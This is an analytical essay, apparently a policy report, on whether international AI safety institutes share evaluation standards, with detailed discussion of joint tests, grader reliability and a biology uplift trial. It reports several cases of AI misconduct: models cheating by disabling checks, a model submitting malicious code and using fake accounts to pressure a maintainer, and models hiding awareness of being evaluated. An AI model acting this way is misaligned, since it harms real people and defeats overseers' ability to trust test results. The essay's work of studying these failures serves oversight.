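The Joint Statement is more definite about what testing is for. It calls for assessments to directly inform measures to reduce risk, for instance by comparing a result with a tolerance level set in advance. Assessors should repeat the assessments at regular intervals, before and after release, and keep their estimates falsifiable. But each member may apply assessments and weigh risks against benefits in its own way. The members therefore agree that results should lead to decisions, but have not settled which decision should follow from a given result.

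Before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that how much risk to accept is a question of values and best left outside the Network. This advice protects the evaluators' standing as scientists. It also leaves a gap, because no one can tell from a test result whether action is needed until someone has decided how much risk is too much.

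The members also rely on different people to act. UK AISI reports weaknesses to developers, who may fix them. CAISI's mandate is to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, so its results should change what companies in general do. The EU AI Office can enforce the law. UK AISI relies on governments as well as developers, because governments can prepare while safeguards on the best models keep a dangerous capability from becoming cheap and widespread. The delay may be short, since UK AISI put the lag between closed and open models at four to eight months.

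UK AISI's evidence shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from government testing. The institute describes two attempts to get past the safeguards of leading models released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, and the second took more than seven hours and a new method. UK AISI was working with developers on such flaws, so its tests may have contributed. But the two attempts involved different models, and the institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to developers' effort. It has also found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

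### Doubts that two research camps share

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have long disagreed about which harms matter. Ethics researchers tend to study injustices that AI already causes, while safety researchers try to anticipate dangers from growing capabilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured how much the two fields engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took an existing collection of safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They then used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

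About 95% of the ethics and safety papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, though few papers in either field did so.

The most common theme in these 163 papers, found in about 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers, was that claims about safety must be backed by evidence. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. A safety paper warned that a tool for detecting whether a model "believes" a sentence might be detecting negation instead. Both groups question whether a test result means what people take it to mean, which is the first thing to settle before using the result to make a decision.

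The figures need some caution. The theme covers any discussion of safety evaluation, so the count includes favorable papers as well as doubtful ones. A language model coded the themes, and nobody checked its coding against independent human judgment. The 163 papers are also unusual because their authors had already chosen to take the other field seriously. The study supports the modest conclusion that researchers who disagree about what AI will do to people can still raise the same objections to a test. This is mildly encouraging for the government evaluators, who might agree on what good testing is before they agree on the danger.

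### A trial with 153 novices

Haas's sharpest test is how experts respond when evidence undercuts their causal beliefs. Biology provides a case. By early 2025 models were beating specialists on written tests, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many people inferred that such models could help a beginner make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference in a laboratory.

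They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together these core tasks approximate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got equipment and goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

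Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells.

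Other results from the trial favor the models. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, the best estimate was that the AI group succeeded 1.4 times as often, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results therefore make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they are compatible with a moderate one, and they don't show what later models can do.

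In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit Active Site lists the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, among the funders of its trial. Developers had something to gain from a reassuring result, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), from later the same month, found that models substantially helped novices with biology tasks on a computer. The two results are compatible if the obstacle for beginners is laboratory work rather than planning.

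### Who changed their minds?

The best record of how experts responded is *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Before the results were known, they surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

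This looks like a reasonable response to an inconclusive trial. It also fits what the respondents said about the opposite case. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk would only about double. They thought novices' laboratory skill was one of several factors in the risk. But the respondents were forecasters and subject specialists, few of whom would have had a testing program to defend.

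Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, worked for an evaluator. Writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, he accepted that the risk from AI in biology was then lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He still advised developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows the need, because safeguards take months to build. He also argued that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He revised the causal belief but kept the policy advice, and he gave reasons for both.

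Righetti has since turned to a different danger. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that AI coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools. The change in technology is a good enough reason for the shift, and Righetti had already conceded the earlier point in public, though a skeptic might say that the experts found another threat when the first one weakened.

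UK AISI had more at stake because, two months before the trial's publication, it had reported in the Trends Report that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between heavier use and success in only one task, growing cells, and did not find one. The conflict is limited because UK AISI did not say in that passage that novices did better with a model than with the internet alone, and the trial's estimate for heavier use was too imprecise to exclude a benefit. UK AISI also reported that models multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable protocol by 4.7, but the trial did not score written plans.

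UK AISI does not seem to have publicly revised these claims. Its list of posts, which runs to October 26, 2026, includes nothing about the trial and no second edition of the Trends Report. The institute probably knew about the trial, because Alex Anwyl-Irvine, whom it lists as a contributor to the Trends Report, sat on the trial's advisory board. The institute's biology posts from October 2026 deal with coding agents and with safeguards for specialized biological models, and Righetti's recent work covers similar subjects.

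This silence falls short of Dunlop's standard, which required the institute to answer the challenge or withhold its advice. But UK AISI is not acting like an interest group either, because it pays for studies that could embarrass it. It commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial with 157 participants that tested whether AI helps less skilled attackers. In biology, the institute has said it aims to publish more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory. Other scientists need those data to work out why heavier users did better in the institute's research but not in the trial.

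## Do they agree on what makes an evaluation valid?

Haas's third criterion concerns the standards by which experts accept or reject a finding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science first set out such standards in detail in July 2026, in *Best Practice*. This guide covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, often by passing them to a second language model. It describes each step of an evaluation, from defining the test's purpose to correcting its faults.

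The guide is for third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test models for businesses and governments, and it assumes they will use tests built by others. Because it advises outsiders, it shows which standards the ten members will jointly recommend but doesn't commit them to meeting those standards themselves.

### Purpose, construct and benchmark

The evaluator first decides what the test is for, such as comparing models or assessing the risk that a model will assist cyberattacks. The evaluator then defines the measurement construct, which is the ability to be measured. The Network's example is answering graduate-level science questions. A good definition also states what it excludes and separates the parts of a compound ability. Otherwise, a model that reads badly might appear to be bad at science.

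The evaluator then considers construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s because they could not observe a trait such as intelligence directly and had to infer it from people's answers. Mathematical reasoning in a language model poses the same difficulty, since a model might solve a problem by reasoning or by recalling a similar one, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. The Network therefore advises evaluators to explain how each task relates to their definition and to real applications, compare the benchmark with others on the same subject, and discuss its weaknesses.

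Most evaluators will look for a suitable public benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model has trained on the questions, or on others in the same format, so that its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces contamination but makes the test harder for others to check. Evaluators should ask whether the questions are numerous and varied enough for the result to apply beyond them. A human baseline helps them interpret scores, because 10% may be poor on one test and impressive on another.

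The Network acknowledges that automated grading may lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a machine to grade instead of the ones they care about. For instance, a test of whether a model can plan an experiment could become a test of whether it can pick the best plan from a list. The Network recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate, and checking automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample of answers.

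### Identical conditions or the best conditions

Once evaluators have a benchmark, they write a protocol that fixes the questions, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring method. Testing every model under identical conditions makes the models easier to compare, but a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and the resulting low score is poor evidence of what that model could have done.

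The Network resolves part of the conflict by treating scoring and answering separately. Evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria, but how far they standardize the conditions under which models answer depends on what they want to learn. They must hold the prompt constant if they want to find out whether it works better with one model than with another. If they want to find out what each model can do, they should look for the conditions that bring out its best performance.

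Tuning each model separately introduces a new source of error. An evaluator may work harder on one model or know it better, and any gap between the scores would then partly reflect that difference. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Even so, two members with different purposes could both follow the guide and publish different scores for the same model.

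Capability elicitation can also go too far. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts until the model does well on a set of questions may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model look more capable than it is. To prevent it, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions lets the evaluator see by hand how the model behaves.
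- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, is for trying out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, supplies the reported score. The evaluator does not look at it until the tuning is over.

The Network calls failing to separate tuning from reporting "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, because a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

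Some settings can change a score without changing the underlying model. More reasoning effort usually improves performance, at a higher cost. Companies that host the same model may compress it differently or let it read less text at once. A developer's safeguards may cause the model to refuse tasks, so the evaluator should record whether the safeguards were on and justify the choice.

The members' standards differ on how much effort evaluators should put into drawing out what a model can do. The Network wants them to elicit ability to whatever level suits their purpose. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities and tendencies a model probably has. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers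 who sign the code must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and its expected use. An evaluator worried about misuse could satisfy both standards, but one who follows only the Network's guide can choose a purpose that requires much less effort.

### Running and debugging

Before a full run, the evaluator tries the test on a few questions to catch faults. The Network advises keeping complete logs, including every input and output, the model version and the settings, because an average score cannot show why a model failed. The logs may show that the model misread the instructions, refused, or gave a good answer in the wrong format, or that the company hosting it had set it up badly. A large gap between the evaluator's early results and the developer's published scores is a warning of bad setup.

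Models sometimes cheat by looking up answers online, using a solution left in the test environment, or disabling a check their work would have failed. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task does not need it and use another model to scan transcripts for cheating.

Faults like these undermine what the *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate within the test setting and free from methodological flaws. The code suggests showing this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of transcripts. Most of its suggestions closely match ones in the Network's guide.

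External validity is whether results obtained under test conditions hold in real use. A result can be accurate within the test and still lack it. The Network advises evaluators to imitate real use as far as is practical, but even better imitation can't easily remove the risk that a model will behave differently when it notices signs of testing. The Network asks evaluators to report any such awareness that a model expresses, but it accepts that a model may be aware without expressing it, and that measuring this is still a research problem. It doesn't say how much awareness would make a result unusable.

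### From a question about cyberattacks to a conclusion

To illustrate these steps, suppose a ministry asks whether a new model would help unskilled criminals break into company networks. The evaluator's purpose is to assess the risk of cyber misuse. A question-and-answer test can't cover a whole break-in, so the evaluator defines a narrower construct, the ability to find the security flaw in a short piece of code. Suppose also that there is a private benchmark of 200 such problems, on which professionals average 70%.

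The evaluator explores with four problems, tunes the prompts with 146 and keeps 50 for the final test. The model refuses many early requests, so the developer provides a version without safeguards, and the evaluator records the change. On the final 50 problems, this version finds the flaw in 40, or 80%, and the transcripts show no sign of cheating.

With only 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The professionals' average falls within it, so the evaluator cannot confidently say that the model beats them. Protecting the test from overfitting has made the result less precise, since the same success rate on all 200 problems would have given an interval of about 74% to 85%.

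The evaluator can conclude that this version of the model, with these prompts and settings and without safeguards, finds the flaw in about four-fifths of problems like these. The test has not shown that the model could find a flaw in a large, unfamiliar program, use it to break in, or guide a beginner through the attack. It also has not shown whether the public version would refuse. To answer the ministry, the evaluator would need several kinds of evidence that the guide does not cover.

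### What the guide leaves out

The table lists the main exclusions and what each would add in the cyber example. The last column shows whose guidance, if any, the Network recommends instead when it explains the exclusion.

| Left out | What it would add in the example | Guidance recommended instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of results | Whether a score of 80% is cause for concern | None |
| Building new tests | A benchmark closer to a real break-in | None |
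| Agents | Whether the model can carry out an attack over many steps | NIST, METR and academic researchers |
| Safeguards | Whether the public version refuses, and how easily people can get around the refusal | None |
| Propensities | How likely the model is to attack a system unprompted | None |
| Human uplift | Whether beginners do better with the model than with an internet search | RAND |
| Expert assessment | Whether the model's work meets a professional standard | None |

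Much of the members' most important work is of these kinds. UK AISI's main tests, for example, include simulated attacks by agents and attempts to get past safeguards. The Network says new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and it plans to cover agents next, so the scope may be narrow only because the work is being done in stages. Still, agreement on the simplest tests is weak evidence that members would agree on harder ones.

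The February 2026 list of principles was broader than the July guide in some ways. According to UK AISI, members agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately in their reports and make the main findings clear to nonspecialists. They also agreed that results should be repeatable in principle. The July guide has no section on reporting. It also has no step for testing in different languages and cultures, which the February list included.

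Members' essays on some of the five questions left open in February go beyond the guide. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers complete products, including the filters, tools and company documents around the model. External validity becomes the main concern for these systems. A general model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay out the wrong refund. The institute advises evaluators to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its memory and tools. For a medical documentation system, it recommends testing with summaries of real kinds of clinical conversation rather than multiple-choice questions.

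Such realism makes results harder to compare, because each test fits one product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists comparability among the unsolved problems. For interpreting results, it says evaluators should name the failures that would be unacceptable whatever the overall score, and can otherwise compare the system with its earlier versions, human performance or similar products. This works well when an organization wants to know whether one product is ready for one job. It helps less when a ministry asks whether a general-purpose model endangers the public, because the ministry can't list every use in advance.

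According to the AI Security Institute, the French essay on limited resources recommends first establishing which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. It then suggests starting with light tests, which quickly show whether a deeper study is worthwhile. An evaluator who follows this advice must consider what a result would mean before seeing it, which would partly fill the gap the guide leaves.

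However, a light test with little elicitation may miss an ability that a thorough one would have found. The Network regards it as an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power are good practice. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes related research, partly written by its AI Office, on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers.

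### Whose standards are they?

The guide's closest precursor is a US draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), released for public comment on January 30, 2026. In it, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting the results. The Network's guide follows the first two and omits the third. Since the Network's members had NIST's text on analyzing results, they must have chosen to leave the subject out, though they may have done so to keep the guide short and not because they disagreed.

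The main text of the Network's guide refers to NIST AI 800-2 ten times, and the guide's principles for designing a protocol come from it. The February consensus appeared about two weeks after the NIST draft, and NIST said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts. This fits the suspicion that an expert consensus may follow the strongest state. But other members also contributed. The division of questions into three sets comes from UK AISI's elicitation protocol, and the guide refers readers to Singapore's testing kit for advice on trials and graders.

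The EU's contribution is harder to see. The Network notes in a footnote that the EU code requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. These standards are commitments for developers under the code, while the Network only recommends its own. METR (2025) has put the same three standards into a template for developers' safety frameworks, so they have spread beyond governments. The code's glossary has no entry for construct validity, which comes near the start of the Network's guide.

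The evaluators worked out much of this themselves. At least 11 of the 27 entries in the bibliography of the Network's guide come wholly or partly from government bodies in the United States, Britain, Singapore and the EU. None lists an institute from the other six members. One researcher, C. Ududec, who co-wrote the log analysis paper by UK AISI and CAISI, is named on seven entries. The joint standards therefore rest mainly on the work of four members, which the other six have endorsed.

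Most of the remaining entries are by academics or by nonprofits such as METR and RAND. Several apply ideas from social science to AI, and Wallach and colleagues call the evaluation of generative AI "a social science measurement challenge" in their title. Yet no entry is older than 2024, and none is a classic work of psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. The Network seems to have borrowed construct validity from AI researchers who had already adapted it. The idea of keeping tuning questions apart from evaluation questions also comes from machine learning, where researchers have long held back data to detect overfitting.

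Other parts of the guide are specific to AI. Psychologists know that people may cheat or behave differently under observation, but testing people has no equivalent to the choice of hosting company. The advice on elicitation, language models as graders and faulty hosting comes from experience with AI models, much of it in the institutes and groups close to them. Academics are still adding to this advice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports its researchers' findings to NIST on how reliably agents perform, and the Network recommends research on the same subject.

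Haas requires experts to share standards, but they can borrow them from others. Borrowed standards let outside scientists check the evaluators' work by rules they already know. But borrowing makes it harder to distinguish the evaluators from a discipline or profession, since most careful machine-learning researchers could accept nearly everything in the guide.

### Is agreement on method enough?

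The guide arguably meets Haas's criterion. It gives members shared reasons to distrust a result if the model had trained on the questions, the evaluator had tuned the prompts on the evaluation set, or the automated grader disagreed with human graders. Scientists often agree on how to measure something long before they agree on what the measurements imply. The guide also indirectly limits how evaluators can interpret their results. An evaluator who set out to measure skill at finding flaws in code cannot then claim to have measured skill at breaking into networks.

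The case against agreement rests on how specialists in psychological testing generally define validity, as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. A test may therefore be valid for ranking models but not for predicting attacks. By this definition, community members who have not agreed on how to interpret scores agree on only part of what makes an evaluation valid.

The guide's wording is also mild. It says evaluators should "consider" whether a test measures the intended construct. The Network sets no minimum number of questions and no level of agreement that an automated grader must reach with human graders. The guide's glossary describes preregistration (settling aims and methods before collecting data) as best practice, but none of the guide's steps includes it. Two members could follow the whole guide, obtain the same score and report opposite conclusions about the danger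 to their governments.

The case against seems stronger, because governments need to know what a model could do in the world, and they cannot learn that from a score until someone interprets it. UK AISI's results on novices in biology, for example, differ from those of Hong and colleagues. To judge what each result establishes, experts need standards for choosing a comparison group, setting the number of participants, and reasoning from harmless laboratory tasks to real weapons. The Network has not yet agreed on any of these. Its members could probably agree on whether a model's score on a written biology test was sound, but that would not settle whether the model makes an attack more likely.

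## Do their tests give comparable results in practice?

If the government institutes share standards for valid tests, two institutes that test the same model in the same way should reach compatible findings. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no later one. All three took place before the Network issued its guide to automated evaluations, so they show how well members' results agreed without it. No published exercise yet shows whether members' results agree more closely with the guide.

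The second exercise compared models' safeguards across languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The third tested agents and had two parts (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School math, reading comprehension, and a test in 14 languages | United States, Britain and Singapore | Comparison with reference answers |
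| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | A language model, then people |
| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two language models, then people |
| Agents, July 2025: cyberattacks | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks | Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia | Whether the agent found a hidden piece of text |

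The pilot offers the most direct comparison, because three institutes ran the same benchmarks separately. In the language and fraud tests, Singapore ran the models on its own platform, Moonshot, and sent the answers to the other members to grade. This removed many of the differences between testers, so these tests couldn't measure them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises, although both did translation, grading and analysis, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. So there is no evidence on whether the two would get the same scores as the other members if they ran the tests themselves.

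### Three scores for one model

In the pilot, the US, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B the same school math problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US institute measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to their limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

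The pilot's organizers thought this benchmark was probably saturated, and each problem has a single number as its correct answer. If a test this simple can produce a six-point gap by accident, harder tests probably produce larger ones. But how the teams dealt with the gap is good evidence that they share validity criteria. They agreed on what would count as an explanation and looked for it in the same records, and one team changed its result.

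The reading test turned out differently. It includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision with completeness, the US institute got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The US team had asked the model to reason first and had refined detailed instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The teams had no error to correct, because the United States had measured what the model can do with help and Britain what it does with plain instructions. They discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompts, which would be more informative than any one of the three scores.

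### When is a gap larger than chance?

Two institutes can also get different scores by chance. Suppose each tests the same model on 200 independent items from the same large pool, and one reports 60% and the other 66%. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such items. For a proportion *p* on *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 3.5 points for the first score and 3.3 for the second.

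The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The 6-point gap is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they call a difference real. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the results show neither disagreement nor close agreement between the institutes. Each institute would need roughly 500 items for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors.

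If both institutes use the same 200 items, they can learn more by comparing results item by item. Items that the model gets right in both tests, or wrong in both, do not contribute to the gap. Suppose the model gets 16 items right only in the second institute's test and 4 right only in the first's. The gap is still 12 items, or 6 points, but its standard error falls to about 2.2 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors and probably real. If those counts were 36 and 24, the gap would be the same size but only about 1.6 standard errors. Institutes can do this paired analysis only if they share item-level results, as they did in the pilot.

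The US and British institutes' reading scores in the pilot differed by more than nine points, with margins of error below half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap. Chance matters much more in the fraud and data-leak tests. With 156 tasks per language and a pass rate near 46%, the standard error is about 4 points. If the results for two languages are treated as independent, they would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once and gave more weight to patterns of behavior than to exact figures, which seems right for samples of this size.

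### Prompts, tools and token budgets

The July 2025 cyber tests partly examined how the testers' own choices affected the results. Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran two models, labeled E and F, with common settings. Each then changed different settings to see the effect.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on one benchmark, Intercode, and about 11% on the other, Cybench. Two governments could therefore each announce a score for "cyber capability" based on puzzles of very different difficulty.

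Giving two models the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, does not put them under the same conditions. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F's behavior hardly changed, probably because the testers had also restricted which words it could choose from.

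The token budget limits how much text, measured in tokens (word fragments), an agent may use on a task. Model E ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but when the testers doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, it solved almost nothing extra because it had been repeating itself without making progress. Model F tended to give up early instead. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that a low limit could still understate the ability of a more capable model, so a budget that was adequate in 2025 may be too small now.

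Removing a tool also had little effect. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually ran Python through the command line, and without the command-line tool, they reached the command line through Python. Seah and colleagues concluded that a better test would also block these workarounds.

Faults in the test environment were harder to get around. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result.

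The cyber report also contains two readings of the same data. The members who studied prompts compared average scores and concluded that prompts asking for more structured reasoning made the models worse. On Intercode, for example, Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62%. But a statistical model that accounted for all the settings and for differences in task difficulty showed no significant effect from prompts. The second reading is safer, because ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles are not 790 independent items. Even institutes that share their data can reach different conclusions unless they also agree on how to analyze it, and the Network's July 2026 guide leaves that out.

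### Translation and graders

For the language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. A faithful translation can still change what a prompt tests. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired under that law in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement no longer described an infringement.

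Testing agents made translation harder, because members had to translate parts of the software tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would score poorly because of the translation. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern of agents being safer in one language than another, but this much noise might have hidden a real one.

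Grading was another problem. In both exercises, a language model graded the answers and people then graded them again. In the language exercise, the automated and human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The automated grader often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when one user asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, the model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

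The gap was wider in tests of agents. In the fraud and data-leak tests, the two automated graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people counted that as a failure, but an automated grader sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. The automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so evaluators cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

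The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too. For instance, they differed over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders always chose pass or fail, while others marked difficult cases as "not applicable". Still, Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between verdicts on English and non-English answers reflected real differences between the answers.

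Automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the network has no Indian member and that Singapore's instruments scored the tasks Kenya had written. The people most likely to notice grading errors in these languages therefore had the least control over how the grading worked, though the records do not show that this caused the errors.

Members corrected one another's methods. After feedback on the language exercise, Singapore stopped showing human graders the automated verdicts, which might have influenced them, and added a second automated grader. France noticed that the grading prompt asked the model to work out what kind of risk each task posed, which the testers already knew, and tried a simpler prompt. Experts who care whether a result is right are more likely to make criticisms like these than delegates who only need a joint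 report.

### A government and a developer study the same model

Outside the joint exercises, the best-documented comparison concerns Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that took the worst actions in UK AISI's July 2026 incident. Anthropic and UK AISI both published their analyses on October 23. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code.

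UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulations. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

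The institute and the developer agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Their agreement on the facts is not very surprising, since both were studying the same incident. The disagreement matters more, because improved training would make the newer models safer in real use, while getting better at recognizing tests would not.

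Such comparisons may become rarer. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released this next version without submitting it to UK AISI. The US center has stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). But more than 100 researchers and other signatories of an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), have asked developers to let several outside organizations work inside the company and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ.

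### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, had already appeared in the fraud tests of July 2025. One agent, asked to create a false identity and apply for a Social Security number, did so while describing the task as a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other, out of 156 tasks each.

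By December 2026, at least one leading model usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without being convinced of it, and it could behave the same either way.

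Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used different tests and a stricter definition, counting only transcripts in which signals inside the model connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice. The two figures are compatible, but neither can confirm the other because the institute and Anthropic don't share a common measure.

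A model's output is a poor guide to whether it is aware of being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. In its guide, the Network asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses, but with a model like Opus 4.6 this would miss most cases in which the model was aware.

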